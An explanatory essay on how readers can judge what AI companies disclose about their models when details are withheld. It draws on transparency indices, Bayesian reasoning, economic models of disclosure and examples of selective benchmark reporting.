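# Judging what AI companies say about their systems when details are withheld

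## What AI companies publish about their systems and what they withhold

AI companies publish documents describing what their systems can do, how they scored on tests, what harm they might cause and what the company has done to prevent it. Each company is writing about its own product, and it leaves out details that a competitor or an attacker could use. Outside readers therefore have to decide how far to believe a document without seeing all the evidence behind it. A disclosure is any statement a company publishes about its own AI system, whether it fills a long report or one line of a table.

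Most of these systems are foundation models, which developers train on very large collections of text, images or other data and then adapt to many uses. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models.

### The documents

The model card came first. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a one- to two-page record to accompany a trained model. Most of them worked at Google, and they had small, single-purpose systems in mind. Their two worked examples are a smile detector and a program that rates how toxic a comment is. Commercial face recognition systems had made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women, and this came to light only after companies had put the systems into use. A model card was meant to prevent this by stating the model's intended uses and its test results, broken down by characteristics such as age, sex and skin type.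 The intended readers ranged from software developers choosing a model to policymakers and people affected by the model's decisions.

From the start, the model card format allowed companies to withhold details. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card should not oblige a company to reveal proprietary training techniques, and their card for the toxicity program lists the training data as proprietary. They also conceded that a card's accuracy depends on "the integrity of the creator(s)".

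Nearly all popular models that anyone can download now have a model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Of these, 498 had a card, and 376 had cards with safety-specific fields. Many of the safety sections contained only a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, and didn't describe how anyone had tested it or where it had failed.

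A technical report is longer and follows the conventions of a research paper. The developer's researchers write it, usually around the release of a model, mainly for other researchers and engineers. It explains how the developer built the model and how it performs against others.

System cards deal mainly with safety. The developer usually publishes one when it releases a model, describing the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards for customers, journalists and officials as well as researchers. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original model card template predates general-purpose AI and has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. OpenAI attached a system card to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The card describes risks in areas such as disinformation, privacy and cybersecurity, and the measures OpenAI took against them, which included having outside specialists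 try to provoke harmful behaviour.

The risk report is the most recent type of document. In it, a developer argues how large a given risk from its models is, and readers such as regulators and safety researchers have to judge whether the argument holds. Some risk reports are redacted, meaning that passages in the full text have been removed from the public version.

Companies sometimes publish the expected documents late or not at all. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned the company about its public commitments. Publication has been largely voluntary, although California and the European Union have now passed laws requiring some disclosure of risks.

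### Five kinds of claim

The four types of document overlap, so a document's title is a poor guide to what a reader has to assess. Sorting its individual claims is more useful.

Design facts describe how the company built the system, including the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), the training data and the amount of computation. Test scores report performance on a defined task, such as GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice examination covering 57 subjects. A safety conclusion is a judgement that some risk is low enough, or that a safeguard works well enough, for the company to proceed. Incident accounts describe what went wrong. In a small example from the GPT-4 report, OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of test problems, had accidentally got into the training data, and it dropped that test from its results. Statements about internal practice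 describe what the company's staff do, such as how they enforce the acceptable-use rules.

Anyone with access to a model can try to repeat a test, but only people inside the company can observe its internal practice. How to interpret a test result can depend on what the company says about that practice. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar examination, around the top 10% of test takers, and stated that it had done no specific training for the exams. What a reader can conclude from the score depends on whether that statement is true, which the score does not confirm.

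### The GPT-4 report and the reasons for withholding

Before 2023, OpenAI routinely published basic design facts about its models. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) lists 1.5 billion parameters for GPT-2 and 175 billion for GPT-3. OpenAI gave no such figure for GPT-4. It disclosed that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and that it trained the model on public and licensed data and then adjusted it using human feedback. OpenAI wrote that its GPT-4 report would contain no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute (the total amount of calculation used in training), dataset construction or training method.

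A company can present a result in detail while withholding a basic fact behind it, as one graph in the GPT-4 Technical Report shows. OpenAI wanted to show that it could predict a large model's performance from small ones. It fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + c to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, where C is compute and L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI reports that the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. But the graph scales compute so that GPT-4 equals 1, and the report does not give the fitted values of a, b and c, so readers cannot work out how much compute GPT-4 took.

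The report also set a more welcome precedent. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), the report's combination of benchmark comparisons, safety disclosures and plain statements of the model's limitations influenced later releases across the industry.

OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for withholding everything on the list. It did not say which reason applied to which item, so a reader cannot tell whether it withheld the type of hardware because of competition or the risk of misuse. OpenAI added that it planned to show further details to outside parties, who could advise it on how to weigh both considerations against the scientific value of openness.

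Companies most readily cite competition as their reason for withholding information. The proprietary cost of revealing a fact is what the company loses to competitors by doing so, and it can be high whether or not the fact is flattering. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked companies about 100 items of information. Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 of them, that the information was proprietary and that the company was protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google argued more specifically that figures for compute and parameters, combined with a description of the architecture and the data, could give rivals an idea of its approach.

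Google also gave misuse as a reason for withholding details. It said that details of training data could help someone poison the data by planting material where the company will collect it, and that technical figures could help attackers reverse-engineer a model. These risks are real for some details, but not everything related to security is dangerous to publish. Eight of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their models against theft. Wan and colleagues judged that descriptions at that level of detail do little or no harm to security.

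Companies may also withhold details to limit their legal exposure, though mostly outsiders give this reason. It appears neither in the GPT-4 report's explanation nor among the Google justifications that Wan and colleagues list. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) points out that a company may face liability if its training data turns out to contain copyrighted, private or illegal material. Anthropic has since settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Publishing the results of risk tests could likewise help customers who later sue over those risks. A company that withholds details for legal reasons has a motive not to say so, since the admission could help a plaintiff. The lack of such admissions is therefore only weak evidence that legal exposure plays no part, though any claim that it influenced a particular decision remains an inference.

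### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023, is the fullest measure of what AI companies disclose. It consists of 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question with a written standard for an adequate answer. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern the resources used to build a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects afterwards. Examples include whether the developer discloses how much compute it used in the final training run and whether it has a policy to protect whistleblowers.

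The researchers ask each company for a report that answers the questions. If an important company declines, they compile one from public sources. Two members of the team then score every indicator independently. In 2025, they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company sees its provisional scores and can contest them or disclose more. That stage raised the average score by nearly ten points.

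The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. According to the project's web page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025), 7 of the 23 companies contacted (30%) agreed to submit reports, down from 14 of 19 (74%) a year earlier.

The two means are not directly comparable. Wan and colleagues added 55 new indicators, left only 9 unchanged and made several stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, all of which ranked in the bottom half, and the six reports they had to compile themselves received about half as many points as those prepared by companies. Some of the decline is still real. In 2024 AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier. In 2025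 neither company disclosed the same information for its newer model.

Stanford HAI says the whole industry is opaque about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the resulting impact on society. Companies satisfied an average of 15% of the indicators on basic properties of training data, such as its size and the languages in it, and eight of the 13 companies satisfied none. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells language models to businesses, disclosed the compute for their final training run. Ten companies gave no information about energy use, carbon emissions or water.

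Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards work. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives, because companies can use good capability scores to sell a product, while publishing risk results may help someone sue them.

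They also argue that secrecy is largely a choice, since IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on resources and Midjourney and the French developer Mistral satisfied none. This is some evidence against the claim that commercial developers can't disclose such information, but weaker evidence against the claim that disclosure would hurt a developer's business. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and developers disclose the least about compute for the models that probably took the most. A company at the technical frontier may have more to lose from the same disclosure than IBM had.

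The index is a limited guide to what to believe because its scorers award a point when a company's answer is complete enough to meet the written standard. They can see that IBM has stated a cost for its model, but the procedure doesn't include inspecting IBM's accounts. A few indicators cover public objects that the scorers can examine, such as a model's weights (its trained parameters) or its terms of use. For the others, a point means only that the company has made a claim. A score of 95 therefore gives the reader many claims to assess but doesn't measure what proportion of them is true. A company with 14 points may have been accurate in everything it published.

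### Credibility and the likelihood ratio

A claim's credibility is how probable a reader should think it is, given that this source published it in this form. It depends on how probable the claim was beforehand and on the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly publication counts in the claim's favour. For a company's disclosure, this ratio is how many times more likely the company is to publish the claim if it is true than if it is false.

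Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, combines the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false:

odds after publication = odds before publication × likelihood ratio

If H stands for the claim being true and E for its publication, the same rule reads:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

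The vertical bar means "given", so P(E | H) is the probability that the source publishes the claim if the claim is true.

Suppose that a quarter of the second-hand bicycles for sale in a town have new brakes, so the odds that a particular bicycle has them are 1 to 3 before a buyer reads its advertisement. Suppose also that 80% of sellers whose bicycles have new brakes mention them, and that 20% of the other sellers falsely claim to have fitted them. The claim then has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4, which raises the odds to 4 to 3, a probability of about 57%. Counting gives the same answer. Of 100 bicycles, 25 have new brakes and 20 of their sellers say so, while 15 of the other 75 sellers say so falsely. That makes 35 bicycles advertised with new brakes, of which 20, or about 57%, have them.

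The result depends on how often sellers make the claim falsely. If only 2% of sellers with old brakes lied, the likelihood ratio would be 40, the odds 40 to 3 and the probability about 93%. If every seller promised new brakes whether or not the brakes were new, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 25%, however confident the advertisement's wording. An advertisement that doesn't mention the brakes also has a likelihood ratio, so leaving them out can change the odds too.

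When there are several pieces of evidence, the reader multiplies the odds by the ratio for each one, but each ratio has to take account of what the earlier evidence has already shown. A second advertisement in which the same seller repeats the promise has a ratio close to 1, because a seller who lied in the first would very probably lie again. An inspection of the bicycle by a mechanic who has seen neither advertisement has its own ratio.

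## What a reader can infer when a company says nothing

How much a reader should infer from a gap in a company's document depends on why companies leave things out. Economists have studied this since the early 1980s, using simple models in which a seller knows how good a product is and a buyer doesn't. Under the strictest assumptions, a buyer should conclude from the seller's silence that the product is of the lowest possible quality.

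### The unravelling argument

Suppose firms sell products whose quality can be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Each firm knows its own quality and can either prove it at no cost or stay silent, but it can't lie. Buyers pay whatever they expect the product to be worth, so every firm wants buyers to think its quality is as high as possible.

If all firms stayed silent, buyers would estimate each firm's quality at the average, 50. A firm with a quality of 80 would be underestimated, so it would disclose, as would every other firm above 50. Buyers would then know that a silent firm is between 0 and 50, and would estimate it at 25. That gives firms between 25 and 50 a reason to disclose, which lowers the estimate for the remaining firms to 12.5. This repeats until only a firm with a quality of 0 has no reason to disclose. Economists call this unravelling.

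Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result for a more general case and noted that the economist Sanford Grossman had given essentially the same argument. In Milgrom's version, a salesman holds several pieces of data about a product. He can report them precisely, vaguely or not at all, but not falsely, perhaps because the buyer can demand a demonstration or the law requires truthful advertising. The buyer considers why he chose his words, so if he says that the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, she may infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much.

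The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than full disclosure would. Her estimate is therefore never too low. A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy also can't overestimate on average. Since she has no low estimates to offset high ones, she can't have any high ones either, and she always ends up with the estimate that full disclosure would have given her. Milgrom calls her attitude "extreme skepticism" because she assumes that the salesman withholds information only when it is very unfavourable.

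This conclusion holds only if disclosure is free, the buyer can verify it, and she knows that the salesman has something to withhold. Milgrom pointed out that the buyer in his model can in effect verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested that the model could be made more realistic by making communication costly or by making the buyer unable to verify how much data the salesman has. Two accounting researchers, Robert Verrecchia and Ronald Dye, soon developed models of these cases.

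Milgrom analysed the case where the buyer can take in only some of the data. The salesman reports the most favourable items, and the buyer infers that each omitted item is no better than the worst one reported. This milder inference suits a model card of one or two pages, which can't contain every result.

### When disclosure has a cost

In Verrecchia's model (1983), a firm that discloses its quality pays a fixed proprietary cost, however good or bad the quality is.

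Let c be the cost, measured in the same units as quality, and let t be the quality at which a firm does equally well by disclosing or staying silent. Firms below t stay silent. Since every quality is equally likely, the average among them is t/2, and this is how buyers estimate a silent firm. A firm exactly at the threshold would get t − c by disclosing. The two amounts must be equal:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

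If disclosure costs 15, firms of quality below 30 stay silent, and buyers estimate their quality at 15. A firm of quality 20 would be left with 5 if it disclosed, so it does better to stay silent and accept the estimate of 15. A firm of quality 40 gets 25 by disclosing, so it discloses.

Unravelling stops early here, so some of the silent firms are much better than the worst. A buyer learns less from silence as the cost of disclosure rises. At a cost of 50, even a perfect firm would get only 100 − 50 = 50 by disclosing, which is the average for all firms. At any higher cost, every firm stays silent and the buyer's estimate remains at 50.

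### When the firm may not have the information

In Dye's model (1985), disclosure is still free, but some firms don't know their own quality. Such a firm can't prove its ignorance, so buyers can't distinguish it from a firm that is hiding something.

Suppose that each firm has a probability of 0.8 of knowing its quality. Of 100 firms, 20 don't know and have to stay silent, and their average quality is 50. The other 80 know, and those below some threshold t choose silence. There are 0.8t of them, with an average quality of t/2. The average for all silent firms is therefore

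(20 × 50 + 0.8t × t/2) / (20 + 0.8t)

A firm at the threshold does equally well either way, so t must equal this average. Multiplying out gives 20t + 0.8t² = 1000 + 0.4t², which simplifies to t² + 50t − 2500 = 0. The positive solution is about 30.9.

Buyers therefore estimate a silent firm's quality at about 31. About 45 of the 100 firms are silent. Of these, 20 don't know their quality and about 25 are hiding a quality below 31. The threshold is almost the same as in the example with a cost of 15, but the estimate is twice as high because nearly half of the silent firms don't know their quality and so aren't hiding a low one.

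The table gives the results for these and a few other values.

| Assumption | Firms that stay silent | Buyers' estimate of a silent firm |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is free and every firm knows its quality | Only those at 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure costs 15 | Those below 30 | 15 |
| Disclosure costs more than 50 | All | 50 |
| 50% of firms know their quality | Those that don't know, and informed firms below 41 | 41 |
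| 80% of firms know their quality | Those that don't know, and informed firms below 31 | 31 |
| 99% of firms know their quality | Those that don't know, and informed firms below 9 | 9 |

Dye's problem also arises outside markets. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* uses the example of Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general, whose motives were still unclear about ten years later. Unravelling breaks down when people who hear a witness are unsure both of the facts and of how much the witness knows about them.

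### Whether readers are sceptical enough

In all these models, buyers draw the correct conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people do so in an experiment. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or hadn't disclosed. The researchers also asked senders what they thought receivers would do, and receivers what information they thought senders had withheld.

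Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. The amount they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't sceptical enough about undisclosed information.

In the example with free disclosure, buyers who are more sceptical of silence get more information and make smaller mistakes. If buyers treat silence as uninformative and estimate every silent firm at 50, all firms below 50 stay silent. Those firms average 25, so buyers overestimate them by 25 points on average. If buyers instead estimate silent firms at 20, only firms below 20 stay silent, and the average error falls to 10 points.

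Readers of AI companies' documents seldom get the feedback that would teach them this. Unlike someone who buys a bicycle and soon finds out how well the brakes work, they may never learn what a developer left out of a system card. Regulators and safety researchers may be more suspicious than the people in the experiment, but customers are probably more like those people. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, concludes that policymakers should help customers to "understand the sound of silence".

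### Architecture and training data

A company's silence about a model's architecture is close to Verrecchia's case in which disclosure is very costly. A rival can use the details of a successful design and save money by learning which approaches failed. OpenAI's refusal to give the size of GPT-4 was therefore only weak evidence that the number would have embarrassed it.

Suppose that 95% of leading developers with an unremarkable architecture would withhold it, and that 97% of those with an embarrassing one would. A developer's silence then multiplies the odds that its architecture is embarrassing by a likelihood ratio of 97/95, or about 1.02, which is too little to matter.

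Silence about training data needs to be interpreted more carefully, because the phrase "training data" covers several kinds of fact. Competitors could use details of how a developer filtered its sources and in what proportions it mixed them, whatever those details are. But a company that had licensed all its material could say so without revealing its filtering or proportions. Disclosure about permission would mainly harm companies with something bad to disclose, such as those that had copied books illegally and would be giving evidence to people who might sue them, so the unravelling argument partly applies again.

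If a company doesn't say whether it had permission to use its training data, a reader can reasonably treat the silence as some evidence that it didn't. The evidence is limited because licences may contain confidentiality clauses, and a company that has collected billions of web pages may not know the legal status of each one. A reader can reasonably give almost no weight to a company's silence about the proportions of its training data that came from different sources.

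### Companies that depend on other companies' models

Many businesses build products on models they didn't train, and they can't disclose what their suppliers never told them. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how such vendors answer customers' questions on the GovAI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions that a coalition of US state and local governments designed for companies selling them AI systems. The researchers analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers independently scored the answers from 1 to 3 for how much information they contained, then settled disagreements by discussion.

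Vendors did best at explaining what their systems were for, with 16 of the 39 forms receiving the top score. Twenty-two forms received the lowest score for training data. One vendor wrote only that its dataset was "collected with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one forms reported no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned some measure of performance without giving a number. None of the vendors that reported results had used a publicly available dataset, so a buyer would struggle to compare the results.

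The interviews support both of the standard explanations for silence. Some vendors feared that competitors would obtain their answers through freedom-of-information requests for government records. One said of the company's methods, "that's our edge". Others had built their products on models such as GPT-4 and had no access to information about the original training data, its licences or the model's internal design. Kuehnert and colleagues describe this as "inability—not unwillingness", a practical example of Dye's model.

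These explanations come from the vendors, who are unlikely to volunteer that their results were poor. Ignorance is still a convincing reason for not describing training data, since a vendor using GPT-4 can't describe data that OpenAI has kept secret. It is a less convincing reason for not reporting performance, because a vendor can test its own product even if another company trained the underlying model. Competition doesn't explain missing results well either, because rivals can learn little about a method from its score. A buyer therefore has more reason to worry about a missing score than about a missing description of the training data.

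Scores may also be missing because some customers don't want them. One public official told the researchers, "We don't want to get technical about how [the AI] works", and wanted to know only how it would solve the problem. Vendors also knew that the completed forms would appear in a searchable public collection, and several treated them as a chance to advertise. The unravelling argument depends on buyers wanting the information and thinking less of a seller who withholds it. If vendors don't expect buyers to react this way, they may leave out good results as well as bad ones.

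A buyer who can question the vendor can learn more than someone who can only read the document. Asking whether the vendor has measured its system's error rate, and on what data, forces it to say whether the information exists. If the vendor answers truthfully, the buyer no longer has to guess whether it lacks the information or is withholding it. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the forms to start this kind of conversation.

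### Finding out whether the company is really silent

Information that seems to be missing may only be in another document. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) measured how often this happens. They searched for evidence on 20 aspects of how developers had made 26 models that can write code, from 10 publishers. The aspects ranged from licences and privacy to workers' pay and carbon emissions.

A language model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, read each document and answered five yes-or-no questions about each aspect. The questions became stricter, from whether the document mentioned the aspect at all to whether it gave something a reader could verify, such as a figure or a link. Each document received a score from 0 to 5. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 230 scores by hand, and the estimated rate of exact agreement with the model was 76%. A high score means that the developer disclosed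 specific evidence, whether of good or bad practice.

When Xu and colleagues looked only at model cards, 55% of the combinations of model and aspect scored zero for lack of evidence. They then followed the cards' references to technical papers, dataset descriptions, code repositories and pages about the publisher. That share fell to 34%, and the average score rose from 1.77 to 2.82. More than a third of the apparent gaps came from reading only the card.

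Information missing from a model card may be published elsewhere. Hugging Face provides a field for carbon emissions in its model cards, and all 26 cards lacked it, although several of the technical papers contained emissions figures. An automatic tool that compiles information from model cards listed energy consumption as missing for OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, even though the tool had found the model's technical paper, which reports that the initial training consumed 131 megawatt-hours.

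Some of the remaining gaps may be false too. Xu and colleagues searched the technical papers by keyword, so they could miss unusually worded passages, and they didn't follow references from one document to the next. For five of the models, the documentation listed only the data from the later stages of training. For four of them, the researchers found the original training data by tracing each one back to the model its developer had adapted.

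The documents checked also contained nothing about working conditions for 85% of the models and nothing about fair wages for 73%. When nearly all developers are silent on a subject, one developer's silence does little to distinguish it from the others. Nor does their silence show that disclosure would do them much harm. The paper on StarCoder, a model from the BigCode project, for example, gives an hourly pay rate of $7.30 for its workers and mentions differences in minimum wages between countries.

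### Promised and routine disclosures

A reader can infer more from silence when a company has promised to publish something or usually does. A promise suggests that the company has the information or expects to get it, so ignorance is a less likely reason for the silence. Earlier publication of the same kind of fact suggests that the company can tolerate any harm from disclosing it. With both explanations weakened, the reader has more reason to accept the unravelling argument, that the company is silent because the information is unfavourable.

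In 2025, for example, Google released Gemini 2.5 before publishing its model card. To interpret the delay, a reader needed to know how often harmless causes delay such documents. Suppose developers publish on time in 90% of cases when their tests find nothing worrying, and in 60% of cases when the results are worrying. A missing card on the day of release is then four times as likely if the results are worrying (40% against 10%). A reader who initially gave worrying results a 10% probability would raise it to about 31%.

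If developers with good results are late 30% of the time, the ratio is only 40/30 and the probability rises to about 13%. These figures are invented, but they show why a missed date alone didn't justify concluding that Google was hiding a dangerous result. A longer delay is stronger evidence, because staff shortages and slow approvals explain a few days better than several months. Once the card appears, the reader can judge the results it contains, but people will already have used the model without them.

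A developer can also weaken the expectation that it will publish a model card with each release. It may describe an early release as a preview and say that no card is due until the final version. Someone deciding whether to use the preview still lacks the information, but the developer hasn't broken its usual practice, so the reader has less reason to suspect a bad result.

Xu and colleagues found two other cases in the documents they collected in August 2026. Both concern carbon emissions, but the reasoning is the same as for safety tests. The StarCoder2 paper gives emissions for the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions and says an estimate for the 15-billion version will follow. The researchers found no estimate in the paper or the larger model's card. A reader in a hurry could easily overlook the omission, as the researchers' own scoring system did. It gave the larger model full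 marks because the model's card refers to the paper, which contains emissions figures for the smaller versions.

Fear of helping competitors is an unlikely reason for this gap, because the project had already published the equivalent figures for two versions. The developers may never have finished the calculation, or they may have neglected to add the figure, since researchers don't always return to a paper after publishing it. The broken promise is a reason to ask for the figure, but only weak evidence that the developers were concealing it.

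The technical reports for the OLMo 1 and OLMo 2 models give emissions of 69.78 and about 154 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that combines different greenhouse gases, but the OLMo 3 report contains no emissions information. The developer had already calculated and published emissions twice, so neither cost nor ignorance seems a strong explanation for the omission. Taken alone, the omission would suggest an unfavourable number.

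The other disclosures for OLMo 3 make this less likely. The model received full marks for evidence on energy consumption, which is closely related to emissions and would be odd to disclose if the aim were to hide them. Its total score across all aspects was also higher than OLMo 2's, at 69 against 56. A company becoming more secretive would probably have cut more than one item. The change still makes it harder for readers to compare the models' emissions.

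For safety tests, a company's earlier documents are the best guide to what is routine, because most of the companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index didn't publish risk tests with their models. If a developer has reported the same test for its last three models and omits it for the fourth, it very probably knows how to run the test and has accepted the drawbacks of publishing the result. In Dye's terms, the probability that it has the information is close to 1, so the estimate for a silent firm is low.

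In Dye's model, uninformed firms are of average quality because their ignorance has nothing to do with how good their products are. But a developer chooses whether to test an AI model for, say, its ability to help with cyberattacks. If it reports no result, it may have withheld a bad score, or it may never have run the test and so lack that evidence for any claim that the risk is low. A reader who can't tell which happened should still give less weight to the developer's conclusion.

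Some results may be dangerous to publish in detail, but the developer can usually still state that it ran the test and explain in general terms why it is withholding the result. Such a statement would barely help a competitor or an attacker, so the potential harm of disclosure is a poor explanation for leaving it out.

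## How a reported test result can be accurate and still mislead

A company can publish an accurate test score and still give readers the wrong idea of its model. Reporting a score involves choosing which benchmark (a standard set of test problems) to use, which version of the model to run, how many attempts to allow, what software to put around the model and which rivals to list beside it. The developer makes most of these choices, often after seeing some of the results. If it could have found settings that gave a mediocre model an equally high score, readers learn little from the score, because a mediocre model is about as likely to be reported with it as a good one (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

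### Which tests and which rivals

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. One version of its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, has 40 rows of test results, including some on which a rival did better. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. But only 17 of the 40 rows give a score for Fable 5.1, and Astra is ahead in 15 of those.

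A blank doesn't prove that OpenAI was hiding a defeat, since testing a rival's model takes time and money, and the company addresses some of the gaps in footnotes. But Astra's record of 15 out of 17 covers only the tests OpenAI chose to publish, and readers don't know which tests it left out. Even two scores in the same row may not be comparable. On a test called BenchCAD, for example, the Claude scores reflect three modifications to the test, according to a footnote.

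Developers also decide which subjects to report on. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models. It found little about effects on society, and reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. A reader who sees only the published scores may conclude that a model is good in general, even though its developer has mostly reported what it can do.

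### How many attempts

A developer can give a model one or several attempts at each task and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. On SRE-Bench, a test of analysing software without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. OpenAI published both figures for both models. If it had compared Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's one-attempt score, the gap would have grown from 32 percentage points to 43.

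Readers can't reliably convert one kind of score into the other. If a model solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, it solves the task at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a system succeeds on 55.9% of single attempts and its attempts are independent, it has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. Sol reached only 68.7%, because it tended to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. The developer therefore has to state how many attempts it allowed, and preferably the one-attempt score too.

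### Picking the best run

A developer can also repeat a whole test and publish the highest score. This inflates the result even if all the runs are equally good, because scores vary by chance.

Suppose that a test has 200 questions and that a model has an 82% chance of answering each one correctly. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically falls from the model's long-run average, is

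√(0.82 × 0.18 / 200) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points

Now suppose the developer runs the test ten times and publishes the best score. The best score stays below a given level only if all ten scores do. For this to happen half the time, each run needs a 93.3% chance of staying below that level, since 0.933^10 is about 0.5. In a normal distribution, that level is 1.5 standard errors above the average, or about 4 points here. The developer can therefore expect to publish a score of about 86% for a model that averages 82%, although the model did achieve the published score in one of the runs.

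Most of the gain comes from the first few runs. With the same standard error, the best of two runs is 1.5 points too high on average, the best of five is 3.1 points too high, and the best of twenty is 5.0 points too high.

These figures are an upper limit for repeated runs on the same 200 questions. A real model answers some questions correctly almost every time and others almost never, so its score varies less between runs than it would if every question were equally hard. If it answered the same 164 questions correctly every time, every run would score 82%, and picking the best run would not raise the reported result.

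Outsiders seldom learn how many runs a developer made. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the Astra launch post and found that several scores changed after publication. The reported rate at which Astra hallucinates, or makes false claims, on an internal test fell from 4.2% to 2% and then returned to 4.2%. Fable 5.1's reported score on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. The FrontierMath percentages fit a test of about 40 problems, so the drop of nearly ten points amounts to about four problems.

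OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the run and the set-up, and that it had made fixes so the numbers were its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suggested the company might be "benchmaxxing", meaning re-running tests under different conditions to maximise the scores.

Readers can't tell from the changes which explanation is right. Several changes made Astra look better, but two Anthropic scores on a health test went up, and OpenAI reversed its most flattering revision. The number of runs would help, but the archived copies don't include it. Reuel and Hardy also pointed out that Astra's system card doesn't give the number of items in the hallucination test, so readers can't calculate a standard error for it.

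### Private variants and released models

A company can raise a score more by choosing among different versions of a model than by repeating a test on one version. The best-documented case, from 2025, concerns LMArena, a website then known as Chatbot Arena. Its users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores, and the difference between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 17-point lead would win about 52% of the time.

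*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that LMArena let some developers privately test several variants of a model without publishing all the scores. It identified 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google that were tested between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. It found none from academic laboratories.

The researchers couldn't see the private variants' scores, so they ran their own experiment. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is unremarkable. If the margins are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11, and the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 21 points too high by luck.

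Real differences between variants add to this. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. The researchers also simulated the effect, but the paper reports inconsistent results. It gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in a summary, but about 50 points from twenty in the main text. Under the same assumptions, testing more variants can't reduce the expected gain, so the simulation is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard.

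LMArena replied that it publishes a score only for the model the developer releases. In *Our response*, it argued that the bias disappears quickly as users cast new votes. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would label the released model's score as provisional until that model had collected 2,000 new votes. The programmer Simon Willison objected that LMArena hadn't dealt with the incentive to submit dozens of models and keep only the winner.

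Both sides have a point, because selecting the top-scoring variant rewards both luck and appeal to LMArena's users. New votes gradually remove the effect of luck, but the developer has still chosen the variant that those users like most, which may not be the best one for other purposes. Singh and colleagues showed how specialised this advantage can be by training a model on varying amounts of LMArena data. Raising that data's share of the training mixture from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely resembles LMArena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits for other tasks.

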